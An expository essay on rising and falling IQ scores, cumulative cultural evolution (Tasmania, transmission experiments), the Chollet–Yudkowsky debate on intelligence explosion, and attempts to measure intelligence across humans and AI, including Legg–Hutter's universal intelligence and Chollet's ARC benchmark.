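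Giangrande's team studied 1,187 twins in Louisville, Kentucky, who took three successive versions of the Wechsler children's test between 1957 and 1999. The gains were not strictly proportional to the subtests' loadings on general ability, since nonverbal scores rose more than the loadings predicted and verbal scores rose less. But when the researchers compared children by date of birth instead of by test version, verbal scores as a whole had risen slightly more than nonverbal ones. The method of comparison can therefore affect which abilities seem to have risen most. Some earlier studies had also found gains that fit a rise in general ability.

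When invariance fails, total scores cannot show how much general ability changed, though it may have changed. The figure of 76 for our great-grandparents is therefore not equivalent to a score of 76 today. One can still compare generations on each task. American children in 2002 did better than those in 1947 on every subtest, including Information, where the gain was smallest, so they rank higher on this battery however one weights its parts. But the battery covers only what its makers chose to test, and nobody has comparable records of how well children in 1947 could judge livestock or find their way without a map. In Norway, even this limited ranking becomes uncertain after 1993, because the balance between matrices, words and arithmetic changed.

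### Luria's interviews and the habit of abstraction

Flynn himself attributed the rise to people learning to use their minds differently. He suggested that a child in 1900, asked what dogs and rabbits have in common, might have answered that you use dogs to hunt rabbits. The test gives full marks for saying that both are mammals.

His favorite illustration came from the Soviet psychologist Alexander Luria. *On One Expedition for the Study of Cognitive Processes* (Khan, 2014) recounts how Luria led a team to Uzbekistan and Kyrgyzstan in 1931 and 1932, when the Soviet state was bringing schools and collective farms to remote villages. Luria's *The Making of Mind* describes long, informal interviews with villagers, many of whom could not read. He asked one man which of four things did not belong: a hammer, a saw, a log or a hatchet. The man said that all of them were needed, since the saw and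 the hatchet were for cutting the log. When told that three of them were tools, he replied that tools were no use without wood.

Luria also told villagers that all bears in the far north, where there is snow, are white, and that Novaya Zemlya is in the far north. Then he asked what color the bears there were. Villagers without schooling often answered that they had never been there and that he should ask someone who had. Many could not repeat such a problem accurately, because they heard it as several separate statements. People with even a year or two of schooling usually sorted the objects by category and drew the expected conclusion.

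Luria thought that schooling and collective work had given people new ways of thinking. The American psychologist Michael Cole, who edited the English edition of Luria's book, suggested in his foreword (Cole, 1976) that the villagers already had these ways of thinking and had learned to apply them to the odd problems that psychologists set. That would mean the difference Luria saw was one of habit rather than kind. Cole's interpretation seems more likely, because a year or two of school is very little time to acquire a new mental faculty, and it was reasonable for villagers not to vouch for bears they had never seen when a stranger from Moscow asked.

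In a TED talk, Flynn argued that industrial societies went through a similar change more slowly. He estimated that 3 percent of Americans had mentally demanding jobs in 1900 and 35 percent a century later. In *Shattering Logic to Explain the Flynn Effect* (Cato Unbound, 2007), the psychologist Linda Gottfredson objected that he relied mostly on analogies, usually with sports, and on a historical shift in thinking that he merely declared "undoubtedly" real. Her criticism of the evidence he had is fair. Most American children in 1900 went to elementary school, so Luria's villagers are not a close match for them.

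*Confirming the Cognition of Rising Scores* (Fox and Mitchum, 2014) provided better evidence by comparing people born twenty years apart, tested at the same age, on how well they could continue a series of letters or words. To continue A, C, E, one has to ignore the letters themselves and attend to the size of the step between them. People born later looked for such abstract relations more readily than people born earlier with the same overall ability. Fox and Mitchum had predicted this difference, which would make invariance fail.

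### Schooling, nutrition and health

Longer schooling could have taught the habit of abstraction. In 2018 Stuart Ritchie and Elliot Tucker-Drob combined studies of more than 600,000 people and estimated that each additional year of education raises test scores by 1 to 5 points. Five additional years would then add 5 to 25 points, which makes schooling the strongest single explanation. It also fits the larger gains among adults, but it explains less of the rise among young children, because seven-year-olds in 1960 and 1990 had spent about the same time in school.

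Better nutrition and medical care are other common explanations, according to *Increasing IQ Test Scores and Decreasing g*, a study of Austrian test-takers. Iodine deficiency can impair the developing brain. James Feyrer and colleagues estimated in 2017 that iodized salt, which American companies introduced in 1924, raised scores by about 15 points in the most deficient quarter of the population and by about 3.5 points nationally, which is only about a decade's worth of the rise. Zena Stein and colleagues found in 1972 that Dutch men whose mothers had gone hungry while pregnant in the famine of 1944 and 1945 scored as well as other men at age 19. A short famine may do less harm than years of poor food, but the result makes it hard to attribute most of the Dutch gains to nutrition before birth.

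Any environmental explanation of the rise faces a paradox about genes and environment, which Flynn describes in Scientific American's *Solving the IQ Puzzle*. If genes account for 75 percent of the variation in adult scores within a generation, environment accounts for 25 percent, and a difference of one standard deviation in environment changes scores by 15 × √0.25, or 7.5 points. A rise of 24 points would then require the average environment to improve by 3.2 standard deviations, which would make a typical childhood of eighty years earlier worse than 99.9 percent of childhoods today.

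In 2001 Flynn and the economist William Dickens proposed a model in which high heritability is compatible with a large environmental rise in scores, because small advantages multiply. A child who is slightly better at reasoning reads more and finds cleverer friends, which improves the child's reasoning further. Much of this gain appears as genetic in twin studies because genes produced the initial advantage. When schooling or work improves a little for everyone, each person also benefits from more capable companions, so the average can rise a long way. The model does not identify what started the rise.

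### The reversal in Norway

Scores have stopped rising or begun to fall in several countries. In Norway the decline began with men born after 1975. Some researchers blamed genetic change, on the theory that people with lower scores were having more children. Bernt Bratsberg and Ole Rogeberg tested this in *Flynn effect and its reversal are both environmentally caused* (2018), using conscription scores and family records for men born between 1962 and 1991.

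Researchers compared brothers with the same mother and father. If less able couples have more children, the population average falls because the mix of families changes. But brothers have the same parents, and each inherits a random half of each parent's genes, so a brother born in 1985 has no genetic disadvantage on average compared with one born in 1978. A purely genetic decline would therefore not appear between brothers, after adjusting for the slightly lower scores of later-born sons.

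Bratsberg and Rogeberg found the rise, the turning point and the decline among brothers too. This is strong evidence against genetic change or immigration as the main cause, since neither alters the difference between brothers. In *Norwegian IQ scores are falling* (2019), Bratsberg and Rogeberg call any genetic effect over the period negligible but say they have not identified the environmental cause. The Nordic review mentions two possible causes: reliance on digital tools for arithmetic and a vocabulary test full of dated words. Both fit Nordmo and colleagues' finding that the arithmetic and word tests account for most of the decline. If they are the cause, Norwegian recruits may have lost some skills without becoming less able in general.

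### The direction since 2000

Recent studies show mixed trends. *Domain-specific patterns of the Flynn effect*, a study from the University of Vienna, combined more than 3,000 changes in test scores between 1909 and 2025. The trends ranged from a loss of 0.11 points a year to a gain of 0.30, depending on the ability. The researchers warn that these trends are hard to interpret because the tests did not always measure the same abilities in the same way over time.

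Even scores on figural reasoning tests, which used to rise fastest, have declined in places. *Measurement-Invariant Fluid Anti-Flynn Effects in Population—Representative German Student Samples (2012–2022)* reports a decline among 15-year-olds that remained after the researchers allowed for changes in the difficulty of individual questions. The students took the test on paper in 2012 and on computers in 2018 and 2022, and the correction may not fully remove the effect of that switch. In contrast, *Generational IQ test score changes and the positive manifold of intelligence* (Oberleiter, Wurzer and colleagues, 2025) reports gains on most subtests among Austrian military pilots and air traffic controllers tested between 1992 and 2016. These were selected groups, so their results may not hold for Austrians in general.

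Older Europeans' test scores have also risen. *Executive Function Flynn Effects are Independent of Psychometric g* (2026) compares people tested between 2005 and 2022 and finds gains that differ by skill and country. Numeracy rose by only 0.07 to 0.08 standard deviations, or about one IQ point. Most of the gains shrank considerably after adjustment for age and education, and the gains did not reflect a rise in general ability.

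## Tasmania and how far accumulated knowledge explains what people can do

Ten thousand years ago a few million people lived on Earth, and none of them had metal tools or writing. Today there are more than eight billion, and twelve people have walked on the Moon. Human genes changed little in that time, and the modern rise in intelligence test scores is far too small to account for this difference in what people can do. The difference in ability between chimpanzees and people is at least as large as the one between these two eras, but chimpanzee and human brains also differ greatly.

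People draw opposite conclusions from these two comparisons. One can argue from the comparison with chimpanzees that a moderate change in the brain brought an enormous change in power, so a further improvement might do the same. But the comparison with prehistoric people can be used to argue that power grew enormously with almost no change in the brain, so a better brain alone might achieve little.

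The facts behind the two arguments are compatible, because chimpanzees lack both a human brain and a human culture, while in the second comparison the brain stays nearly the same and the culture changes. Anthropologists use the term cumulative culture for knowledge and techniques that people build up over generations beyond what one person could invent alone. *The swashbuckling anthropologist* (Clarke and Heyes, 2016) summarizes the anthropologist Joseph Henrich's view that people can live in so many habitats because of the products of this process, not because individuals are smart. If he is right, a population could lose much of its technology while its members' brains stayed the same. Henrich thinks this happened in Tasmania.

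### What the Tasmanians may have lost

People walked to Tasmania from mainland Australia about 34,000 years ago. Between 12,000 and 10,000 years ago, rising seas flooded the land bridge and left their descendants on an island 200 kilometers from the mainland. *Demography and Cultural Evolution* (Henrich 2004) reports that the Tasmanians' toolkit had only about 24 items when Europeans arrived. People on the mainland had almost all of these and hundreds more, including boomerangs, spear-throwers, nets and sewn bark canoes.

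At Rocky Cape in northern Tasmania, archaeologists found one bone tool for every three stone tools from 7,000 years ago, one for every fifteen from 4,000 years ago, and none after about 3,500 years ago. Fish bones disappear from sites across the island by 3,800 years ago. European visitors reported that Tasmanians were amazed to see them catch fish and refused to eat any.

Some archaeologists argue that these were sensible choices on a cold coast with plenty of seals. Henrich replies by comparing the Tasmanians with the people of Tierra del Fuego, at the tip of South America, who lived in a similar but colder climate and also hunted seals. The Fuegians fished with nets and barbed spears, sewed skins into capes and leggings, and made bone-tipped arrows in 14 steps with seven tools. There were at least twice as many Fuegians as Tasmanians, and they kept in touch with larger groups to the north.

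The archaeologist Rhys Jones had written of a "slow strangulation of the mind" in Tasmania. Henrich instead assumes that all human groups have the same cognitive abilities and tries to show that isolation alone could have caused the losses.

### How a small population loses a skill

In Henrich's model, each of *N* learners tries to copy the most skilled person of the previous generation. Most copies are worse than the original, typically by an amount *α*, which is larger for skills that are harder to learn. Copies also vary by an amount *β*, because learners make different mistakes and try different things. Occasionally a lucky mistake or a successful experiment makes a learner better than the person they copied, and the next generation copies that learner.

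For the bell-like distribution that Henrich uses, the average copy is worse than the original by *α* − 0.577*β*, and the best of *N* copies is better than the average copy by *β* ln *N*, where ln is the natural logarithm. The change in skill per generation is therefore

Δ*z* = −*α* + *β*(0.577 + ln *N*)

Suppose *α* is 8 and *β* is 1. The average copy is about 7.4 units worse than the original. Among 4,000 learners, the best copy is about 8.3 units better than the average one, so it surpasses the original by 0.9. Among 1,000 learners, the best copy is 6.9 units better than average and falls short of the original by 0.5. In the smaller group, each generation therefore learns from a slightly worse master than the last, and the skill declines even though people learn as well as before.

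Skill holds steady when *N* equals *e* raised to the power *α*/*β* − 0.577. The table gives this threshold for skills of different difficulty, assuming *β* is 1.

| Difficulty (*α*) | Learners needed to keep the skill | Change per generation, 4,000 learners | Change per generation, 1,000 learners |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 83 | +3.9 | +2.5 |
| 7 | 616 | +1.9 | +0.5 |
| 8 | 1,674 | +0.9 | −0.5 |
| 9 | 4,550 | −0.1 | −1.5 |

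If the number of learners fell from 4,000 to 1,000, the skill of difficulty 8 would be lost, while the easier skills would keep improving more slowly. Henrich sees this pattern in Tasmania, where stone tools became somewhat finer while bone tools disappeared. Jones had estimated that 4,000 people lived there at European contact. Excluding children, about 1,000 people would have been learning each skill if men and women learned different ones.

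The model also explains why a lost skill might never come back. A gifted Tasmanian could have invented a good fishing net, but the next generations would have made worse and worse ones. Henrich considers a rival explanation, in which small groups lose techniques by chance, for example when the few people who know one die without teaching it. He argues that random losses would not be concentrated among the hardest skills, and that people would eventually have reinvented whatever was useful.

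### The dispute over the evidence

Tasmania may be a poor example of the process. According to *Population size does not explain past changes in cultural complexity* (Vaesen, Collard and colleagues, 2016), the bone point is the only kind of object that archaeologists can be sure the Tasmanians gave up. Making one took little more than breaking a long bone and rubbing the end on a rough stone. The Tasmanians went on making baskets, seaworthy bark canoes and waterproof shelters, which were all harder to make. If the hardest skills disappear first, the Tasmanians should have lost these before they lost bone points.

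Henrich himself had written that the Tasmanians lost or never developed the other missing items. Everett Bassett has also questioned the fish bones, suggesting that they came from the stomachs of butchered seals. Henrich replied that seal bones continue through the whole record but fish bones do not. He also thinks people used some of the bone tools to make warm clothing, so a simple tool may have belonged to a more complex craft.

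Vaesen and colleagues also object to the assumption that everyone copies the best person. Studies of small societies often find that children learn mainly from their parents, and simulations in which people copy only their parents, or only the majority, produce no link between population size and skill. Henrich, Boyd and colleagues reply in *Understanding cumulative cultural evolution* that children learn first from their parents and later copy people who do better. Aka boys in central Africa, for example, learn from great elephant hunters.

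The reply is convincing on this point, because the mathematics still holds when a population mixes the two kinds of learning. If half of the learners copy the best person and the other half contribute nothing, the population needs to be only twice as large. The mathematics fails only if hardly anyone learns from people outside their family.

Comparisons of living societies give conflicting results. Vaesen and colleagues found eight studies that tested population size alongside other possible causes of tool complexity, such as the risk of running out of food. Only two found that larger populations had more complex tools, and one of those covered ten societies in Oceania. *Population thinking and natural selection in dual-inheritance theory* also mentions the anthropologist Dwight Read's objection that some small populations maintain highly complex technologies.

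Henrich and colleagues reply that three of the six negative studies used the same or very similar data and that another contained no test. They also argue that researchers should count the people who share information rather than use census population, because a small band that trades and marries with its neighbors belongs to a much larger pool. This correction is fair, but it makes the theory harder to refute, since nobody has a good measure of the pool for most societies.

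The reply left the Tasmanian archaeology for a separate paper, so it does not answer the objection about bone points. A clearer case of loss comes from northwest Greenland. In the 1820s an epidemic killed many of the older Polar Inuit, and the survivors no longer knew how to make kayaks, bows or fishing spears. They went without these tools until migrants from Baffin Island taught them again in the 1860s. Their brains cannot have changed much in forty years. The case is good evidence that technology depends on people passing on knowledge, although the sudden death of experts is a simpler cause than the slow decline described by Henrich's equation.

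### Experiments with groups and chains

Researchers have tried to reproduce these processes in the laboratory. In 2013 Maxime Derex and colleagues showed groups of two to sixteen people how to make a simple virtual arrowhead and a complex virtual fishing net. The net earned more, but small groups were much more likely than large ones to lose the ability to make it. In a later study by Michael Muthukrishna and colleagues, people who could learn from five predecessors kept up image-editing and knot-tying skills better than people who could learn from only one.

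An experiment with paper planes had the opposite result. Fay, De Kleine and colleagues (2019), in *Increasing population size can inhibit cumulative cultural evolution*, had 543 students build planes in chains of eight generations. When students saw one plane from the generation before, the last generation's planes flew 1.21 meters farther than those at the start. When they saw two, the gain was only 0.22 meters, and when they saw four, there was a loss of 0.23 meters. Neither of these two changes differed reliably from zero.

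Students in the larger groups had better planes to copy, but they copied less accurately, perhaps because they had too much to remember. In the experiments where larger groups did better, people could pick out the most successful example and ignore the rest. A larger population therefore seems to help when learners can find the best example to copy. None of these experiments compared groups nearly as large as 1,000 and 4,000 learners.

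In 2019 Derex and another group of colleagues tested whether people have to understand a technology to improve it. They gave French students a wheel with a movable weight on each of its four spokes. Each student had five tries at placing the weights to make the wheel roll down a one-meter track as fast as possible. The students worked in 14 chains of five, and each student after the first in a chain saw the previous student's last two arrangements and the wheel's speed with each.

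Two things affect the wheel's speed. It spins up more easily when the weights are close to the axle, and it gets a better start when its center of mass begins higher. After their five tries, the students predicted which wheel would be faster in each of ten pairs.

The average speed on the last try rose from about 124 meters an hour for the first students in the chains to 146 for the fifth. The maximum was about 154, so the chains closed more than two-thirds of the gap. But the students' understanding of the wheel did not improve. The first students averaged 4.6 correct predictions out of ten and the fifth averaged 4.5, only a little better than guessing.

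In another 14 chains, students also passed on a written theory, but the wheels improved no faster. Of the 56 students who received a theory, only six received one that covered both factors. Those who received a theory about one factor understood that factor better and the other worse, apparently because they tried only designs that fit the theory.

The result supports Henrich's view that selective copying can account for much of what people attribute to insight. But from the beginning the students favored arrangements of the weights that gave the wheel a good start, so they had some feeling for the physics that the test may have missed. The experiment also had no comparison group of people who made all 25 tries alone, so it cannot show how much passing on designs contributed.

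Högberg, Lombard and colleagues repeated the study with 90 people in Gothenburg and saw the same improvement in speed (*Human socio-technical evolution through the lens of an abstracted-wheel experiment*, 2024). They argue that such an experiment records what people do but reveals little about how they think. They also describe a version from Lyon, in which François Osiurak and colleagues concluded that nonverbal reasoning about objects helps people refine a technology. *Cognitive requirements of cumulative culture*, a study of basket-making, likewise argues that reasoning about causes helped beginners design and improve their baskets.

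Understanding probably matters most when circumstances change. *Shared intentionality, reason-giving and the evolution of human culture* points out that a person who copies a technique without knowing why it works may be unable to adapt it when the usual materials run out. The experiment used the same wheel and track for all five students in a chain, so it could not show this advantage of understanding.

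Even baboons can take part in a chain of learning in which performance improves. In *Cultural evolution of systematically structured behaviour in a non-human primate*, each baboon saw a pattern of lit squares on a screen and tried to touch the same squares from memory. Its answer, including any mistakes, became the pattern for the next baboon. As the patterns passed from one baboon to the next, they became more regular and the baboons reproduced them more accurately. But a computer passed the patterns on, and baboons in the wild have no comparable way to do this.

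### Chollet and Yudkowsky

In 2017 these questions became part of a dispute about artificial intelligence. Some researchers expect an intelligence explosion, in which an AI designs a better AI, which designs a still better one, until machines are far more intelligent than people. François Chollet, who created the deep-learning library Keras, argued against this in the essay *The impossibility of intelligence explosion*. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky answered it passage by passage in *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017), published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which he helped to found.

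Chollet asked readers to imagine a gifted person of ten thousand years ago. This person would have spoken one language with fewer than 5,000 words, would never have learned to read, and would have met few intellectual challenges. Chollet held that human intelligence lies mostly in civilization, including its books, tools and institutions, and that each brain is only one part of that system. He concluded that a superhuman brain in a human body today would achieve about as much as a smart person does. As evidence, he pointed out that people with exceptionally high IQs do not have exceptional control over the world.

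Yudkowsky most often answers that the same could be said of chimpanzees. A chimpanzee is also part of a larger system and depends on its surroundings, yet this did not prevent people from becoming far more capable. Even the cleverest chimpanzees do not build rockets, but it would be a mistake to infer from this that no human could reach the Moon.

For the same reason, he thinks we can learn little from the achievements of the cleverest people about what a better brain could do. Suppose a new mental mechanism needed ten genetic variants, each carried by half of the population. All ten would occur together in only about one person in a thousand, too rarely for selection to favor the combination. Complex mechanisms must therefore be nearly universal within a species, and Albert Einstein had the same kind of brain as everyone else. This is a good reply to Chollet's point about IQ, because that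 point concerns only the narrow range of human brains.

Experience with apes raised in human homes also supports Yudkowsky. In 1931 Winthrop and Luella Kellogg began raising a young chimpanzee, Gua, alongside their infant son. For nine months she had much the same upbringing as the boy and was ahead of him in some physical skills, but she never learned to speak. Chimpanzees can learn skills from one another that they have not invented themselves. In 2024 Edwin van Leeuwen and colleagues reported that 14 chimpanzees had learned to work a food dispenser from trained companions, after their groups had failed to solve it for three months. But no group of chimpanzees has built up anything like human technology, even when people have helped them start.

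Yudkowsky notes that someone in 1517 could not have told from the design of an air conditioner that it would cool a house, because nobody yet knew how the pressure and temperature of a gas are related. But that person could have learned this relationship. People in 1517 lacked knowledge that people have today, while chimpanzees also lack the ability to acquire it.

Chollet's account does explain how little a human brain can do without a culture, which Yudkowsky's reply mostly passes over. In 1861 the explorers Robert Burke and William Wills starved in the Australian interior, where the Yandruwandha people lived well. The explorers ate the same fern as the Yandruwandha but probably did not prepare it properly, so it made them weaker. The only member of their party to survive did so by living with the Yandruwandha.

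Yudkowsky's best example of a mind that did not use accumulated human knowledge is AlphaGo Zero, a program that taught itself the board game Go in 2017. It started with only the rules and in three days surpassed the best human players, who had thousands of years of study to draw on. He sees no reason why a machine could not do the same with scientific reasoning.

The program still had to learn by trial and error, playing nearly five million games against itself in those three days and keeping what worked. It could do this because a game of Go takes a computer very little time and few resources, and always ends with a clear result, which is not true of most experiments in medicine or engineering. Vinding notes in *Why Altruists Should Perhaps Not Prioritize Artificial Intelligence* that AlphaZero, the program's successor, practiced for a day on hardware that people had developed over decades.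 A machine can evidently rebuild some human knowledge very quickly, but how much depends on the time and resources each test takes.

### When knowledge starts to accumulate

A simple calculation can reconcile the two comparisons. Suppose each generation keeps a fixed share of the techniques it inherits and adds one new technique. The number of techniques levels off at 2 if each generation keeps 50 percent, at 10 if it keeps 90 percent, and at 100 if it keeps 99 percent. A modest improvement in memory or copying can therefore greatly increase how much a species knows.

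The effect is even greater when people make new techniques by combining old ones, because the additions then grow with the stock. If each generation adds 4 percent to its stock of techniques and loses 5 percent, the stock slowly shrinks, but if it loses only 3 percent, the stock doubles about every 70 generations for as long as the rates hold. In Adler's terms this would be a superficial difference in kind, because a small difference in retention determines whether a species accumulates knowledge.

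On this account, a change in the brain made cumulative culture possible, and culture then produced most of the growth in what people can do. Brains have hardly changed in the last ten thousand years, so that period cannot show that better brains would achieve little. The comparison with chimpanzees does not show that the next improvement in brains would matter as much as the last, because our ancestors may have crossed a threshold that can be crossed only once. Chollet's strong conclusion, that a superhuman brain would accomplish no more than a smart person, does not follow from the history he cites.

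His weaker point, that a better mind would still depend on its tools, is harder to dismiss. Vinding imagines that everyone wakes up tomorrow with an IQ of 200. Cars would drive no faster and power stations would produce no more energy. Many machines already run at 15 to 40 percent of the efficiency that physics allows, so nobody could double their efficiency more than once or twice. Dependence on existing tools would slow people down at first, but it is weaker evidence of how far they could eventually go. Most of the growth in human power came from new kinds of machine, and someone who knew only horses could not have worked out the limits of travel from a horse's efficiency.

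## Attempts to put all minds on one scale

Chollet and Yudkowsky disagreed about whether a machine could be far more intelligent than people. That question is easier to discuss with a scale that covers both machines and people. Ordinary intelligence tests compare people only with other people, and a set of tasks for different kinds of minds needs a rule for how much each task counts. In 2007 the computer scientists Shane Legg, who later co-founded the AI company DeepMind, and Marcus Hutter proposed such a rule in mathematical form.

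### Universal intelligence

Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, condensed dozens of earlier definitions of intelligence into one, the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. An experimenter cannot tell a pigeon its goal in words, and may not be able to tell a machine either, so they defined goals by rewards. At each step the agent, which can be any person, animal or program, takes an action and receives an observation and a reward. An environment is a rule that determines each observation and reward from everything that has happened so far. One environment might be chess against a particular opponent, and another might give a small reward whenever the agent presses a different button from last time. The total reward in any environment is at most 1.

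An agent *π* then has the score

Υ(*π*) = Σ<sub>*μ* ∈ *E*</sub> 2<sup>−*K*(*μ*)</sup> *V*(*π*, *μ*)

The sum runs over *E*, the set of all environments that a computer could simulate, including those that involve chance. *V*(*π*, *μ*) is the total reward that the agent earns on average in environment *μ*. *K*(*μ*) is the environment's complexity, which is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. A trillion zeros have low complexity because a short program can print them, while a trillion coin tosses almost certainly have no description much shorter than the full list. The factor 2<sup>−*K*(*μ*)</sup> is the environment's weight, which halves with each additional bit of complexity.

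The weights cannot all be equal, because there are infinitely many environments and the sum would have no limit. Legg and Hutter gave simple environments more weight because they consider it intelligent to prefer simple explanations. Nearly everyone asked to continue 2, 4, 6, 8 answers 10. The formula 2*k*<sup>4</sup> − 20*k*<sup>3</sup> + 70*k*<sup>2</sup> − 98*k* + 48 also produces those four numbers, and its next value is 58. An agent that expects simple patterns will do well on average under these weights, even if it sometimes meets an environment where the answer is 58.

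Simple programs score in a sensible order. An agent that acts at random scores low. A program that keeps a table of which action has brought the most reward after each observation scores higher, and one that also remembers its previous action scores higher still. IBM's Deep Blue, which beat the world chess champion in 1997, scores below even the simple table because it can only play chess. AIXI has the highest possible score. It is an imaginary agent that considers every environment consistent with what it has seen, weights each by its simplicity, and takes the action with the highest expected reward.

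Legg and Hutter's scale has a definite top, but nobody knows how far below it people are. Legg and Hutter thought humans might not score much higher than some learning programs, since much of the brain specializes in handling information from human senses.

### How the reference machine can decide the ranking

The length of the shortest program depends on the computer that runs it, which Legg and Hutter call the reference machine. A task that takes one line in one programming language may take twenty in another. Any universal computer can run another's programs through a translator, so switching machines changes the length of the shortest program by at most the length of the translator. That change hardly matters for a description a million bits long, but it matters a great deal for the weights, because even a ten-bit translator can change a weight by a factor of up to 2<sup>10</sup>, or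 1,024.

Suppose there are only three environments. Their complexities are 1, 2 and 3 on one machine and 1, 3 and 4 on another.

| Environment | Agent A earns | Agent B earns | Weight on machine 1 | Weight on machine 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 0.9 | 0.5 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Y | 0.2 | 0.9 | 1/4 | 1/8 |
| Z | 0.2 | 0.9 | 1/8 | 1/16 |
| **A's score** | | | **0.525** | **0.488** |
| **B's score** | | | **0.588** | **0.419** |

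B leads on machine 1 and A leads on machine 2, although neither agent's behavior has changed. The order changes because A is good at X, B is good at the other two, and the machine determines how much X counts.

Eight years after Hutter proposed the measure, *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) showed that this problem affects even AIXI, the supposedly perfect agent. Leike and Hutter described an environment that gives no reward forever if the agent starts with the action AIXI would choose, and the maximum reward if it starts with any other. They then chose a reference machine that gives this environment nearly all the weight. On that machine, AIXI scores close to 0, while an agent that starts differently scores close to 1. They used a similar method to find a machine on which an agent that does nothing scores arbitrarily close to the highest possible score.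 They called the measure "entirely subjective."

These machines are contrived, as Leike and Hutter say. On any ordinary programming language, an agent that does nothing would probably do badly. Legg and Hutter had also expected that switching between simple machines would make little difference to highly intelligent agents. But nobody has found a principle that picks out the natural machines. One could require a short translator to and from some standard machine, but then one has to choose the standard. And even a machine that isn't contrived can change the order of two agents that are good at different things, as A and B are, and as people and present AI systems are.

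If one mind beats another on every test, it ranks higher however the tests are weighted. Leike and Hutter proved that this can't happen when the tests include every computable environment. For any agent, however foolish, one can design an environment that rewards exactly what it does and punishes whatever a rival does instead. One mind can therefore beat another on every test only if the tests exclude some environments, such as those in which thinking carefully leads to disaster.

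The score is also impossible to compute. Confirming an environment's complexity requires knowing that no shorter program describes it. Some shorter programs run forever, and Turing proved in 1936 that no general method can tell which ones. Legg and Hutter consider this a problem for testing rather than for the definition. Similarly, mathematicians define a random sequence as one with no pattern, although they can only check for particular patterns.

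A practical test has to replace complexity with something computable. José Hernández-Orallo had already done this in the 1990s with his C-Test, whose measure counts a program's running time as well as its length. The test asks people or machines to continue sequences such as a, d, g, j (complexity 9) and c, a, b, d, b, c, c, e, c, d (complexity 14). The answers are m and d. Such a test can put people and programs on the same scale, but only for finding patterns in letters.

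Simplicity may not be a good guide to importance. *Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019) objects that the measure favors agents that do well in simple environments, although almost all environments are complex. Running a hospital or proving a theorem takes far more bits to describe than a game with two buttons, so any one such task gets almost no weight. The general ability behind such skills can still raise an agent's score, because it also helps in simpler environments. But two agents could have nearly the same score and differ enormously in how well they do the work people want from them.

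### The no-free-lunch theorem

Some critics think a general measure of intelligence is impossible in principle. In 1997 David Wolpert and William Macready proved a "no free lunch" theorem about methods that look for the best of a finite number of options by trying them one at a time, without repeating any. Averaged over every possible way of assigning values to the options, all such methods, including random search, do equally well. A method that does better than average on some problems must therefore do worse on others.

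A version for prediction is easy to check. Suppose that all 1,024 sequences of ten binary digits are equally likely. One program predicts that each digit will be the same as the last, and another predicts that it will be different. Whatever digits have come before, the next is as likely to be 0 as 1, so both programs, like every other program, however clever, are right half the time on average.

Legg and Hutter report that Bruce Edmonds took the no free lunch theorem to mean that universal intelligence cannot exist. Chollet used it in his 2017 essay to argue that intelligence is always specialized, and that human intelligence is specialized in the problems of being human.

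But the theorem assumes that every possible world is equally likely, and nearly all of those worlds have no order. In ours, the Sun rises every day and unsupported stones fall. If each digit has a 90 percent chance of matching the last, the program that predicts repetition is right 90 percent of the time and the other only 10 percent. Yudkowsky made a similar argument in reply to Chollet, and Legg and Hutter point out that the theorem doesn't apply to their measure because the measure gives more weight to simple environments. If the critics' argument were sound, it would also show that a person is no better at solving problems than a goldfish or a pair of dice.

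The theorem does show that a mind can be general only relative to the kinds of order it meets. Two minds might each do well in our world by exploiting different regularities, and the theorem gives no way to rank them. This is a problem about weights again, and it is much less sweeping than claiming that general intelligence does not exist.

### Chollet's measure of learning efficiency

In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), Chollet defined intelligence as efficiency in learning new skills and proposed a measure of it. He objected to measuring skill alone, because a developer can give a program almost any level of skill by building in enough knowledge or supplying enough practice. A program that plays chess well after millions of games may be useless at a slightly different game. Chollet accepted that a measure needs a limited set of tasks, and chose tasks like those that people can do.

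In simplified form, a system's credit for a task is

difficulty of generalization ÷ (prior knowledge + experience)

where the difficulty reflects how far the task goes beyond what the system has already met. Suppose two programs reach the same skill at a new game with a difficulty of 10. One uses 20 units of knowledge and practice and gets 0.5, while the other uses 100 units and gets 0.1. A measure of final skill would rate them equal.

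Legg and Hutter's score also favors fast learners, since a slow one misses rewards while it learns. But the score has no penalty for built-in knowledge or for the computing an agent uses. They argued that a rat with human abilities would not be more intelligent than a human just because its brain was smaller. In their measure, a huge table listing what AIXI would do in the early steps scores nearly as high as AIXI. Chollet would count the table as prior knowledge and give it almost no credit.

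The better measure depends on what one wants to know. Legg and Hutter's is more relevant to how much another mind could do, since a machine that knew how to cure every disease would be powerful however it learned this. Chollet's is more relevant to problems that nobody has solved, because no one can supply the answers or enough practice.

With the 2019 paper, Chollet released a set of puzzles called ARC. In each puzzle, the solver sees a few examples of how one colored grid changes into another and has to apply the same change to a new grid. A later version, ARC-AGI-3, consists of small games without instructions. Players have to discover the goal, and they score higher for using fewer actions. *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's 2026 announcement of the model of that name, reports that the model scored 99.9 percent. Greg Kamradt of the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, says in the announcement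 that Astra used its actions more efficiently than the human baseline on 96 percent of levels.

That is a remarkable result on a test designed to resist practiced skill. MindStudio, a vendor of AI software, notes that Astra used an adapter that preserved its reasoning from one step to the next, while the older models in OpenAI's comparison ran under less favorable conditions. So the size of the improvement is uncertain. The ARC Prize team called the result a real step forward in interactive reasoning but warned that a perfect score would not prove general intelligence.

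The test also covers only part of Chollet's definition, because it counts the actions a player takes in the game but not what the player learned or inherited beforehand. A model has trained on more text than anyone could read in many lifetimes, while a person has had a childhood and has a brain shaped by hundreds of millions of years of evolution. Nobody knows how to express these in common units, so nobody can calculate the denominator for either. Chollet also defined difficulty in terms of shortest programs, so the exact value, like Legg and Hutter's, cannot be computed.

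### A general factor in AI models

If one scale fits existing AI systems, their scores on different tests should rise and fall together, as people's do and as other animals' seem to do more weakly. In 2024 Yangjun Ruan, Chris Maddison and Tatsunori Hashimoto analyzed about a hundred language models' scores on benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions or tasks, and found that a single dimension captured roughly 80 percent of the variation. Ryan Burnell and colleagues found a less unified pattern in 2023. They needed three factors, which they called reasoning, comprehension and core language modeling, to describe how 29 models did on 27 tasks.

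A strong general factor is to be expected in such samples, because the models differ so much in size and training, and larger models with more training do better at nearly everything. Testing toddlers together with university students would produce one for the same reason.

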